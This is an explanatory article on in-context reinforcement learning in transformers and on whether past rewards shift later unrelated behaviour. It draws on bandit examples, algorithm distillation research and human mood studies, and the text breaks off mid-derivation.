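# In-context reinforcement learning in transformers and whether reward history biases later behaviour

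## Reinforcement learning inside a context window

In-context reinforcement learning is the ability of a trained neural network to earn more reward in an unfamiliar task as it gains experience, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. The experience is in the network's context, which is all the input it has when it produces its next output, including its earlier actions and the rewards that followed them. A software agent built on a language model has this kind of record whenever its input includes successes and failures from earlier in a long session.

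Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes reinforcement learning as a class of methods for making decisions in sequence. An agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule that chooses its next action based on what it has observed so far, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as one game or one attempt at a maze, after which the environment resets. The agent has to try different actions because the reward scores only the action it took and doesn't directly show whether another would have been better.

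In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network. A forward pass through the network takes in an observation and produces a probability for each action. Learning normally needs a second computation, the backward pass, which calculates how a small change to each weight would change those probabilities. In one common family of methods, the training program then slightly adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. It repeats this over thousands or millions of episodes, and what the network learns is stored in its weights.

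Some networks can skip the second computation after training. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish an ordinary policy, which chooses an action given the current state of the environment, from an in-context learner, which also uses a context that may simply be the history of the task so far. They call a rise in performance as relevant history accumulates in-context improvement. The usual explanation, which they present as a hypothesis, is that training has left the network with some learning algorithm that runs inside the forward pass.

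### How a transformer processes a record of rewards

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler arrangement. Each token represents one round of a game as a short list of numbers that encodes the action the model took and the reward it received.

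The network first multiplies each token by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers, a vector, and adds another vector that marks the token's position. Then comes attention, the step that moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the network computes a query, a key and a value. To update position *t*, it compares the query at *t* with the key at every position *s* up to and including *t*, converts the comparisons into proportions, and adds up the values in those proportions:

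new information at *t* = Σₛ αₜₛ vₛ, where αₜₛ is proportional to exp(qₜ · kₛ / √D)

Here D is the length of the query and key vectors. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and these steps repeat through several layers. A final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score per action, and the scores become probabilities. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the probabilities after round *t* depend only on rounds 1 to *t*. Before the first round, the model's only input is a fixed start token, so its output amounts to a starting assumption about the game.

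If one reward in the record changes from 0 to 1, that token's vector changes, and so do its key and value. This changes the mixture at the last position and therefore the probabilities for the next action. The weight matrices stay the same, just as the 2 and the 1 in the formula 2*x* + 1 stay the same when a different *x* gives a different answer. Training has to find weights for which a change in reward shifts these probabilities in a useful direction.

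The model plays a game by sampling an action, receiving a reward, adding both to its context and running again. Clearing the context erases whatever it learned about the game.

### Six rounds with two arms

The standard test bed is the bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the player must learn by trying them. The name comes from slot machines, so the options are called arms. Suppose the left arm pays 1 with probability 0.4, the right arm pays 1 with probability 0.7, and both otherwise pay 0. The player doesn't know these probabilities and starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. After each pull, the player updates the estimate for that arm to (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2), which is the average payoff with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss added to the real results.

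| Round | Arm | Expected reward | Reward | Prediction error | New estimate for that arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Left | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Right | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | Right | 0.33 | 1 | +0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | Right | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 6 | Right | 0.60 | 1 | +0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |

The prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. After each pull, the player adds a fraction of this error to its estimate for that arm. The fraction shrinks as pulls of that arm accumulate; it is a third on the first pull and a quarter on the second. The same reward can therefore change the estimate by different amounts. A payout of 1 gave an error of +0.67 in round 4, when the player expected little from the right arm, but only +0.40 in round 6, when it expected more.

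The player also explores in round 4, which means it chooses an option to learn about it instead of taking the one that looks best so far. At that point the left arm looked better, at 0.50 against 0.33. A player that always took the best-looking arm would have gone back to the left after one unlucky pull on the right, and might have stayed there for a long time.

Regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. In a bandit problem, the usual measure is the best arm's mean payoff minus the chosen arm's mean payoff, summed over all rounds. Each of the two pulls on the left adds 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, for a total of 0.6. Because the measure uses average payoffs rather than actual ones, round 1 adds to regret even though it paid out, and round 3 adds none even though it paid nothing. The experimenter can compute regret, but the player can't, because the calculation requires the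 true probabilities.

A transformer playing this game has only the six pairs in its context: left 1, left 0, right 0, right 1, right 1, right 1. Nobody programs it to keep a running estimate for each arm. Experiments are needed to determine whether it computes something similar or makes a sensible seventh choice in another way.

### From recurrent agents to transformers

The idea first worked in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a fixed-size set of numbers called the hidden state. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, gave such a network its last action and last reward as extra inputs. They trained it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each. Every bandit had new payout probabilities, so a fixed preference for one arm could not do well. They then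 froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new bandits. It had less regret than two hand-designed methods, UCB and Thompson sampling, and more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. Without the reward input, the network performed at chance. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, published much the same design in the same month. They described it as a slow learner that changes the weights across many tasks and a fast learner that operates through the hidden state. They kept the hidden state across episodes of one task, reset it between tasks, and trained for total reward over all the episodes, so a poor first episode could still raise the total if the network learned enough from it. With 5 arms and 100 pulls, their network averaged 78.7 in reward, against 78.3 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random play. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it averaged 438.9, against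 463.7 for the Gittins index.

A recurrent network must compress its whole history into its hidden state, whereas a transformer can draw on every earlier round still in its context. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trace the shift from recurrent networks to transformers. An agent named TrMRL kept the training scheme of Duan and colleagues but replaced recurrence with attention, and did better on simulated robot control. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent applied the approach at large scale and adapted to new tasks in a simulated 3D world within a few episodes, about as fast as people do. A longer memory improved its performance. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate records of another algorithm learning, and Moeini and colleagues credit that paper with coining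 the term "in-context reinforcement learning". Laskin and colleagues also tried a transformer inside the 2016 training scheme, on a ten-armed bandit, and found no general advantage over the recurrent version. This kind of learning therefore doesn't require attention, which probably helps when histories are longer and more complicated.

### Three kinds of model

In-context reinforcement learning is easiest to study in small transformers trained to do it. The networks that Chen and colleagues study learn about the current game only from action–reward pairs. They are trained either to imitate a learning algorithm or to predict the best action from a record of play. Because the experimenters also choose the range of games, they can often calculate what an ideal learner would do with the same record and measure how far the network departs from it. However, a network trained only on bandit problems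 may be a poor guide to how a commercial assistant behaves.

General language models get their rewards as text. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) treats the model as the policy, the input as the state and the model's answer as the action, and puts past attempts with their rewards in the prompt. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues that, because the weights are fixed, the resulting gains can only come from the growing context. It makes the strong claim that the only plausible explanation is that the forward pass implements some reinforcement learning algorithm.

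The first half of that argument is sound, but the second does not follow, because the context contains the attempts as well as their scores. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two. They let a model retry programming problems and a text-based science game with its earlier attempts in the prompt, and then falsified the rewards. When the scores were inverted, so that the best attempt had the worst score, the model still did much better than it did with no earlier attempts in the prompt, and on the programming problems it did only slightly worse than with true scores. They also ran six models on programming problems with the same five earlier attempts in the prompt each time. Of 360 pairings of model and problem, 147 showed an improvement over having no earlier attempts, and true rewards beat both flipped and random ones in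 only 14 of those. The rewards did have some effect. Showing one model a program made it more likely to write that program again, and a reward label shifted this tendency in the right direction, but by at most about 14% of the effect of showing the program.

This is good evidence against treating every improvement over repeated attempts as reinforcement learning, but it is less clear how far it applies to bandits. An old program is informative even without its score, while a list of arms without their payouts gives almost no information about which arm is best. A model that mostly copies can therefore do well at improving programs but should fail at bandits. The experiments covered open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and mid-range commercial ones, so results could differ for the largest models.

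Developers now routinely train language models further with reinforcement learning that changes their weights. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveys its use to improve reasoning and instruction following. The line between these models and the general language models above is therefore blurry, and what the training rewarded matters more than which group a model belongs to. Training usually rewards success on a single attempt, so it does not reward the model for using an early failure to improve a later attempt.

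Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward directly in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack, with three consecutive episodes of each game in the context and a reward equal to the number of episodes it won. They then tested it on two games that were not in its training. On the code-breaking game Mastermind, it succeeded in 59% of third episodes, compared with 27% for the original model and 21% for a version trained on single episodes of the same games. On mazes, the gap over single-episode training was smaller, at 55% against 45%, and the original model scored 22%. A 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The test covered only three episodes and two games, but the Mastermind result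 is hard to explain unless multi-episode training taught the model to use what happened in earlier episodes.

### What a good or bad run might change

The six rounds described earlier end with three wins in a row on the right arm. A sensible learner uses this record to raise its estimate for that arm. If a third arm then appeared, four payouts in six pulls might reasonably make it look more promising than six losses would, provided arms on the same machine tend to pay alike. The learner would then be inferring the favourability of the environment, meaning how much reward it offers overall, whichever option is chosen.

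Suppose instead that the next item in the context is a request to check a paragraph for errors. The payouts carry no information about the paragraph. A model that checked it less carefully after a winning streak, or became more likely to bluff after a losing one, would show a global shift, which is an effect of past outcomes on unrelated tasks.

A transformer's architecture allows a reward to affect more than the model's estimate of the arm that produced it, because attention at any later position can draw on every earlier token. A model that confines the effect to that arm has learned to do so in training. The results of Kwon and colleagues suggest, by contrast, that rewards in a language model's context often have very little effect even where they should matter. The question is whether a good or bad run changes only a model's estimates of the options it tried or also its wider behaviour,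 and whether the record of rewards justifies any wider change.

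## When past rewards should change behaviour elsewhere

Carry-over is any effect of past outcomes on behaviour towards something other than the option that produced them. It is sound inference in some settings and a bias in others, depending on how the payoffs are related and what the agent had reason to believe about that relationship. The two can't be told apart from the behaviour alone.

### A rich or a poor environment

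Suppose an environment is either rich, in which case every arm pays 1 with probability 0.7, or poor, in which case every arm pays 1 with probability 0.3. The two are equally likely at the start. An agent pulls arm A four times and gets one win followed by three losses. A rich environment would produce that sequence with probability 0.7 × 0.3³ = 0.0189, and a poor one with probability 0.3 × 0.7³ = 0.1029. By Bayes' rule,

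P(rich | one win, three losses) = 0.0189 / (0.0189 + 0.1029) ≈ 0.155

The agent has never tried arm B, but B's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.155 × 0.7 + 0.845 × 0.3 ≈ 0.36. The order of the results doesn't matter, because each win multiplies the odds of a rich environment by 7/3 and each loss multiplies them by 3/7. A win therefore cancels a loss, and this record gives the same odds as two losses.

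Suppose the agent also has an outside option with a reward of 0.4 a round. Before the third loss, B was worth 0.42, so the agent was right to stay. The third loss lowers B's value below 0.4, so the agent should leave if it has four or fewer rounds left. With five or more, it should try B once more, even though the expected reward for that round is about 0.04 lower than the outside option's, because a win would bring the estimate back to 0.42 and further wins could raise it more.

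All of this rests on the assumption that the arms share their fortunes. Other assumptions give different answers from the same four pulls:

| How the arms are related | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of untried B | Best choice for one last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good or both bad | 0.36 | 0.36 | Leave for 0.4 |
| Independent | 0.36 | 0.50 | Try B |
| Exactly one is good | 0.36 | 0.64 | Try B |

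The estimate for A is the same in every row because A's own record is direct evidence about A. If the arms are independent, the estimate for B should stay at 0.5, and any drop is a bias. An agent that let it fall to 0.36 would take a reward of 0.4 over B, which is worth 0.5. If exactly one arm is good, losses on A are evidence that B is good, so lowering the estimate for B moves it in the wrong direction.

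Many environments fall somewhere between these cases. When two arms have the same average payoff μ and the same spread across environments, and one arm's payoff predicts the other's in a straight line with correlation ρ, the right amount of carry-over is

E[B | record of A] = μ + ρ (E[A | record of A] − μ)

The rows of the table are ρ = 1, ρ = 0 and ρ = −1.

An agent may not know which row it is in, and it can't find out by pulling A alone, because all three arrangements make A's record equally likely. If it gives probability *w* to shared fortunes and the rest to independence, B is worth 0.5 − 0.138*w*, and leaving for a last payoff of 0.4 makes sense only when *w* is above 0.725. Calling carry-over a bias therefore requires an argument about what the agent should have believed, which can rest on its instructions or on long experience of the game. A transformer that had trained only on rich-or-poor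 games, and had learned them well, would lower its estimate of B to 0.36 even in a game with independent arms. That would be a mistake in the new game, although the same calculation was correct in every game it had trained on.

Results on tasks that look unrelated sometimes share a cause. If an agent's last five programs failed, its compiler may be broken, or it may be worse at programming than it assumed. Either possibility matters for the sixth program but not for a lottery with stated odds. A clean test for a global shift in behaviour therefore needs earlier outcomes that carry no information about the later task, and an agent that can tell they carry none.

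### The wheel of fortune

Eldar and Niv (2015) report one such test in people in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*. They analysed 56 people who played three games with slot machines. Each game lasted 42 rounds and had three new machines, which paid 25 cents with probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Between the first and second games, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune, rigged so that half the players won $7 and the other half lost $7. In a final test game, players chose between machines from different games, including pairs with equal odds, without seeing the results, so they had to rely on what they had already learned.

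Winning on the wheel raised players' mood in the next game by an average of 0.38 on a scale from −5 to 5, and losing lowered it by 0.97, though the difference was no longer significant by the third game. Players with unstable moods, as measured by a personality questionnaire, preferred the machines they had played after the wheel if they had won and the machines they had played before it if they had lost. Players with stable moods showed no such bias.

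The wheel did not bias players' estimates when they were asked directly how likely each machine was to pay, whatever their questionnaire scores. Players with unstable moods apparently knew how often a machine paid but chose as if its payouts had been worth more, or less, than they were. This counts against the rational explanation that players took a lucky spin as a sign that the experiment paid generously, because that belief should have raised their estimates. An experimenter who had asked only for probabilities would have missed this bias.

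Eldar and Niv ran the experiment on two separate groups, of 30 and 26 people. In each group, the link between mood stability and the bias only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05), so neither choice result is strong on its own. But both groups showed the same pattern, and brain scans of the second group were consistent with it. In people with less stable moods, the striatum, a region whose activity follows prediction errors, responded more strongly to later rewards after a win on the wheel and less strongly after a loss. The brain's response to the appearance of the machines showed no such bias, which makes a general change in alertness a less likely explanation. Changes in how much people explored didn't explain the result.

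Eldar and Niv consider another explanation, that each extra 25 cents is worth more to someone who has just won $7. They reply that most economic research finds the opposite, and that this explanation would not account for why only people with unstable moods showed the effect. They concede that the surprise itself might bias later valuations, with mood changing alongside it but not causing the bias. This concession is helpful for a comparison with neural networks, because a network could show the same bias without anything like a mood.

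In a later experiment, *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood*, Michely, Eldar and colleagues (2020) gave 64 healthy volunteers either the antidepressant citalopram or a placebo for a week. Each volunteer won one wheel-of-fortune draw and lost another, for £7 to £9, and so served as their own control. Before and after each draw, they learned which images gave rewards. Across the whole sample, people preferred images they had seen in a better mood, even after the analysis adjusted for how many rewards each image had given them. Citalopram strengthened this bias after a win but not after a loss, and didn't change how much the draws shifted mood or how well people learned. However, the sample-wide effect doesn't show that the bias is universal, because half the sample was taking a drug that strengthened it after a win.

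The bias may also appear late. In *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, a similar draw changed people's mood without significantly changing how often they picked the better shapes while learning, but differences in preference appeared 24 and 48 hours later.

### Equations for mood

Eldar and Niv put the effect into a small extension of ordinary reward learning. Let *v* be the expected value of an option, *r* the reward and *m* the current mood, which runs from −1 to 1. After each outcome, the model makes these calculations:

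perceived reward = r × fᵐ

δ = perceived reward − v

v ← v + ηᵥ δ

h ← h + ηₕ (δ − h), and m = tanh(h)

Here δ is the prediction error, *h* is a running average of recent prediction errors, and the tanh function maps that average into the range of *m*. The two η values set how quickly expectations and mood change. The parameter *f* controls how mood distorts reward. When *f* = 1, mood has no effect. When *f* = 1.2, a reward of 10 counts as about 11 in a moderately good mood (*m* = 0.5) and about 9 in an equally bad one. When *f* is below 1, rewards look smaller in a good mood and larger in a bad one.

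When *f* is above 1, the model has a feedback loop. A pleasant surprise improves mood, and better mood inflates the next reward, which is then another pleasant surprise. Expectations climb above what the option really pays. Once they catch up with the inflated rewards, mood falls back, ordinary rewards disappoint, and the loop runs in reverse. Eldar and Niv simulated 500 identical rewards of 10. With no mood bias, the model learned the correct value and stayed there. With enough bias, both mood and expected value kept swinging, although nothing in the environment had changed. Their analysis puts the threshold at

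f > exp[(1/r)(1 + ηᵥ/ηₕ)]

which is about 1.2 at the settings they used. The swings need an initial surprise to start them. A model that begins with the correct expectation and a neutral mood never leaves it.

The link from outcomes to mood is the better-established part of this loop. Researchers usually describe it with a happiness equation, which some have also fitted to language models:

happiness(t) = β₀ + Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ (β₁CRⱼ + β₂EVⱼ + β₃PEⱼ) + β₄t

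The sum runs over all rounds so far. CR is a certain reward the person accepted, EV is the expected value of a gamble the person took, and PE is the prediction error when the result arrived. γ, which is between 0 and 1, gives older rounds less weight, and the last term allows for a steady drift in mood. According to *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, this equation accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in happiness ratings in one laboratory and two online datasets, and about half in a clinical one. Prediction errors had more weight than expected values in all four datasets.

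The link from mood back to the value of rewards is harder to measure. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, simulated people with known parameters and checked whether fitting the models recovered those parameters. With a realistic amount of noise in the mood ratings, the true and recovered strengths of this link correlated at less than 0.4, partly because a long memory for past outcomes can produce much the same ratings. They also had 163 volunteers do mood-inducing tasks, most of them twice, two weeks apart. A model that included the link fitted best overall, but the link's average strength was indistinguishable from zero, and a person's estimate in one session did not significantly predict their estimate in the next.

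These results weaken the claim that each person has a stable, measurable value of *f*. Eldar and Niv's correlation between *f* and mood instability was also modest, at 0.30. But the results don't overturn the wheel-of-fortune experiment, because Carrillo and colleagues fitted mood ratings in tasks with nothing to learn, while Eldar and Niv measured choices between machines that people had learned about.

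### What mood might be for

A bias this widespread may be a useful rule applied in the wrong place. The standard example is an animal foraging in early spring, when a fruit tree that does better than expected is a sign that neighbouring trees will soon do better too. An animal that updates its expectations one tree at a time learns too slowly. Under the mood equations, a few good surprises make the next fruit seem more rewarding, so the animal's expectations for the next tree rise faster than its yield alone would justify. This roughly approximates the rich-or-poor calculation, and the animal doesn't need to work out which trees share a cause. When the sources of reward are independent, the same rule produces errors.

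Carrillo and colleagues say this family of theories treats mood as a "representation of momentum". Because prediction errors drive it, mood tracks how fast rewards are improving or declining rather than how favourable the environment is. In an environment that has been rich for a long time, expectations match the rewards, so prediction errors average zero and mood is neutral, yet an untried arm is still worth 0.7. Carrillo and colleagues contrast this with their own earlier model, in which the reward an action brings, minus its cost in time and effort, updates mood directly. Mood then settles at an estimate of how worthwhile action is in general, which is much closer to what the agent in the rich-or-poor example needs to know.

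Bennett, Davidson and Niv tie mood to the agent's own actions. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is its expected return minus the average return the agent would get by following its policy from the same situation. They model mood as a running total of advantages in which older ones fade. Mood is high when the agent's recent actions have been better than its policy's average, and its function is to speed up changes of policy. If recent changes have kept improving returns, the agent can take a bigger step in the same direction. Luck can still affect this kind of mood, because an agent has to estimate advantages from prediction errors, which include luck. Some evidence supports giving actions a special role. Carrillo and colleagues found that mood ratings correlated with recent outcomes at only 0.08 in a lottery, compared with 0.21 in a general-knowledge quiz and 0.24 in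 a puzzle task where people believed their answers decided the result. The lottery also differed in paying out money, so control may not fully explain the gap.

Trimmer, Paul and colleagues (2013), in *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States*, ask what an animal needs to know to make a decision well. In their model, the animal gathers evidence about whether to approach something that might help it or kill it. Two background quantities, expectation and preparedness, are enough for the best possible decisions. Expectation plays roughly the same role as the probability of a rich environment in the example above, and it can change a decision before the animal has any experience of the particular thing in front of it.

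In Eldar and Niv's model, mood changes how the agent values an option's rewards once they arrive, so a losing run on A can't lower the value of B until the agent has tried B. But the agent in the rich-or-poor example should sometimes leave without trying B. Heerema, Carrillo and colleagues (2023) make a similar objection in *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions* and argue that mood also affects choices directly.

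In one experiment, 102 people answered quiz questions and made an unrelated economic choice after each one. The experimenters varied the difficulty of the questions and marked some wrong answers as right to create good stretches, with 76% positive feedback, and bad ones, with 22%. Participants always chose between a small reward with no drawback and €30 with one, which could be a risk of losing €10, a delay, some flights of stairs to climb or a foreign text to copy. They chose the €30 option 5.1 percentage points more often during good stretches. Adding a fixed bonus to the value of that option explained the shift best.

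Since the screen stated the reward and the effort or delay it required, the quiz could reveal very little about either. A bad score might reasonably make someone expect to struggle with the copying, but it is irrelevant to a nine-month wait. This is therefore fairly clear evidence of a small global shift in people. It is hard to tell how large the shift would be in everyday decisions, because an algorithm kept the two options almost equally attractive to each person, and a small influence changes the most choices when options are close. The algorithm also improved whichever option the person had been turning down, which would have hidden some of the effect.

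People also gamble more on an unexpectedly sunny day or after a surprise victory by their favourite team, according to *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*. Heerema and colleagues found only partial support for the idea that good news produces all such effects through a single mechanism. People whose choices about delay shifted more also tended to shift more in their choices about physical and mental effort, but the size of their shift in risk taking was unrelated to the other shifts.

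## Algorithm distillation

Algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a transformer to continue complete records of other agents learning by trial and error, from their first attempts to competent performance. How the transformer responds to a run of poor rewards depends on what followed such runs in those records. Poor rewards and exploration tend to occur together there, so the transformer may explore more after poor rewards, even when the current task gives it no reason to.

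### From learning histories to a learner

Dark Room, one of the test environments, is simple enough to show each step of the method. The agent starts at the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and sees only its own coordinates. One unmarked square is the goal. At each step the agent can move one square or stay put, and it gets a reward of 1 each time it reaches the goal. The episode ends after 20 steps, and the agent returns to the centre. Each possible goal square is a separate task.

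1. The experimenters pick many goals and train a separate agent on each with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. These source agents learn by changing their weights, and each one learns a single task.
2. They save every observation, action and reward in order, from the start of training to the end. The result is a learning history.
3. They train one transformer on excerpts from these histories. It learns to predict the source agent's next action from everything before it in the excerpt.
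4. They freeze the transformer's weights and let it play a new task, starting with an empty context. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out.

Training minimises this loss:

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

Here *n* runs over tasks and *t* over steps. The history *h* contains all observations, actions and rewards up to the previous step, *o* is the current observation, and *a* is the action the source agent took. P_θ is the probability that a transformer with weights θ gives to that action. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. Rewards appear in the formula only as part of the history, so training does not directly optimize the transformer to earn more reward. It earns more because it imitates agents that were improving.

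Algorithm distillation only works if the context spans several episodes. A source agent's policy hardly changes within one episode, so a transformer that sees only part of an episode can do no better than predict that the agent will keep behaving the same way. Over several episodes the agent improves, and predicting its later actions requires predicting the improvement. Earlier episodes also contain the evidence about where the goal is. Laskin and colleagues trained versions with different context lengths on one of their grid environments. Learning began to appear when the context was about as long as an episode, probably because a new episode then starts with most of the previous one still in the context. Near-optimal learning required two to four episodes of context.

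### What the transformer learned

The other environments were harder in different ways. One was a larger Dark Room, 17 × 17, whose goal gave a reward only once per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. In Watermaze, the agent had to find a hidden platform in a three-dimensional maze that it saw only through small colour images. In a ten-armed bandit, the reward was usually under an odd-numbered arm during training and an even-numbered arm during testing.

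Laskin and colleagues compared the method with two main baselines. Expert distillation used the same transformer and the same long contexts, but its data came only from agents that had already finished learning. The other baseline was the recurrent meta-learner of Duan and colleagues, which learns by interacting directly with the training tasks. Laskin and colleagues trained it for a billion steps and treated its final score as a rough upper limit.

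Algorithm distillation matched that limit in the grid environments and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. Expert distillation mostly failed to improve and sometimes got worse as it played. The experts in its data went straight to the goal, so the transformer had no examples of searching to imitate. On the bandit, both algorithm distillation and the recurrent network learned well when the odd arms gave the reward. When the reward moved to the even arms, algorithm distillation still did nearly as well as UCB, the method it had imitated, but the recurrent network did not adapt.

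The transformer also learned in fewer steps than the algorithms it imitated. This is partly because the source algorithms pooled experience from 16 or 100 copies of an agent running in parallel, but each saved history followed only one copy, which therefore appeared to learn very fast. Laskin and colleagues got a similar gain with a single agent by keeping every tenth episode of its history. A transformer that imitates the shortened history makes ten episodes' worth of progress in one. However, the source agents reached slightly higher final scores.

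In another test in Dark Room, Laskin and colleagues filled each transformer's context with play from source agents at different points in their training, from nearly random to nearly expert. The expert-distilled transformer continued at about the level it was shown. The algorithm-distilled transformer improved on the play it was shown, however poor, until it was close to optimal, and it got there sooner when that play was better.

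### A simpler explanation

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of these results don't require anything as general as a reinforcement learning algorithm. The goal in Dark Room stays in the same place across episodes, so a single success reveals it. A transformer could do well by moving at random until it earns a reward, then going back to wherever it last earned one. The post also suggests that the expert-distilled transformer failed to explore because every expert episode ends in success, so the transformer never saw rewards vary and couldn't learn to respond to them.

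This is a strong objection to reading much into the Dark Room results, and probably the Watermaze results, but results on noisy bandits are harder to explain that way. Ma, Zheng and Xiao, whose extension of the method appears below, distilled UCB on bandits where each arm's average payoff was between 0 and 1 and its individual payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.3. A single good payoff is weak evidence of which arm is best, yet the distilled transformers learned about as well as UCB. The method can therefore teach a transformer to combine evidence from many rewards if the source algorithm does so.

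Algorithm distillation does not seem to produce a learner for new kinds of task. Even within Dark Key-to-Door, Laskin and colleagues found no learning on new tasks after training on 1, 9 or 18 tasks, and only a little after 37 to 151. The best transformers had trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks, or 18% and 37% of all possible tasks. Producing the training data requires training a separate agent on each task. Laskin and colleagues say the main limitation is that most environments of interest have long episodes, so several won't fit in an ordinary context.

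### Later versions

Work since then has tried to reduce the amount of data, replace imitation as the training goal, and extend the memory.

In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues built an induction head into the transformer. An induction head is an attention pattern that finds earlier occurrences of the most recent tokens and uses what came next. Transformers often develop such heads during training, but building one in meant that when an agent returned to a square, the network could immediately pick out what had followed its earlier visits. On Dark Key-to-Door, their version used 7.5 million recorded steps to reach about the same performance that Laskin and colleagues had reported with 204.8 million, a 27-fold reduction. This ratio probably overstates the benefit, because Laskin and colleagues had not tried to find the smallest sufficient dataset.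 But in a direct comparison, ordinary algorithm distillation failed on the small dataset.

Good training settings also became easier to find. In one Dark Room experiment, Zisman and colleagues found a good model after trying just over 20 random combinations of settings, while the ordinary method needed more than 400. As a control, they scrambled the built-in pattern so that it pointed to the wrong places. Performance in a three-dimensional version of Dark Room then fell to that of a transformer without the head, so the gain came from finding real matches. Neither version could generalise from only 10 training goals.

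Imitation has another weakness, which is that the transformer copies the source agents' mistakes. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, kept the transformer and the recorded histories but trained the network to predict how much reward each action would lead to. The simplest version minimises

(Q(s, a) − [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)])²

where Q(s, a) is the predicted future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the reward that followed, and *s′* is the next situation. The number γ, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight. When the grid-world agent plays, it takes the action with the highest prediction. A more cautious version, conservative Q-learning, also lowers the predictions for actions that are rare in the data, because a network can easily overestimate what it has seldom seen.

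Across the grid datasets, conservative Q-learning beat algorithm distillation by 28.8% on new goals, and the simple version beat it by 16.6%. On XLand-MiniGrid, a more varied set of grid tasks, Tarasov and colleagues used 1% of an existing dataset. Algorithm distillation averaged a reward of 0.21 in the last episode, compared with 0.39 to 0.45 for three value-based versions. Uneven tuning probably doesn't explain these gaps, because they tried 54 combinations of settings for algorithm distillation and at most 18 for any value-based method on the grid tasks. However, algorithm distillation did slightly better on the small Dark Room when there were few goals and one history per goal, and in simulated robot control it beat a value-based method that had no protection against overestimation.

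Algorithm distillation imitates the histories it is trained on, so their quality mattered a great deal. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first third of each history, when the agent was still a beginner, algorithm distillation never scored above 0.4 on a scale where an expert scores 1, and the value-based methods did much better. When they kept only the last third and covered many goals, it was competitive.

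*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) addresses the problem of long contexts. The system keeps recent steps in full. When that store fills up, a second transformer compresses it and the existing long-term memory into a fixed number of vectors. A learned gate controls how much of the old memory is overwritten. The computation needed for each action therefore stops growing with the length of the history.

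| Environment | Context, ordinary method (tokens) | Context, recurrent method (tokens) | Computation per action, ordinary method (millions of operations) | Computation per action, recurrent method (millions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 240 | 90 | 144.8 | 27.8 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 300 | 216 | 203.4 | 85.9 |
| Robot manipulation | 1,200 | 300 | 1,840 | 130.6 |

The recurrent version earned more reward than ordinary algorithm distillation in both grid environments and generally matched or beat it on robot manipulation. The benefit of its memory was clearest on a bandit task with an interruption. The transformer made 50 pulls, was given a stretch of random actions with zero reward, and then made 50 more pulls on the same arms. An ordinary transformer with a short context lost its early results during the interruption and had to explore again. The recurrent version kept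 them, and it still matched UCB when the interruption lasted 200 steps, although it had trained only on interruptions of 50 steps. Ma and colleagues report that learning through repeated memory updates is less stable and requires more computation. On the interrupted bandit, the recurrent version took about 60,000 training updates to reach its best performance.

### Poor returns as a sign of early training

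An episode's return is its total reward. In a learning history, low returns come mostly from early episodes, when the source agent is still trying things out, and high returns from late ones, when it has settled on a policy. The transformer has to predict the source agent's next action, which is easier if it can infer how far the agent's learning has progressed.

Ma and colleagues give a derivation that helps here. A transformer that has minimised the loss predicts

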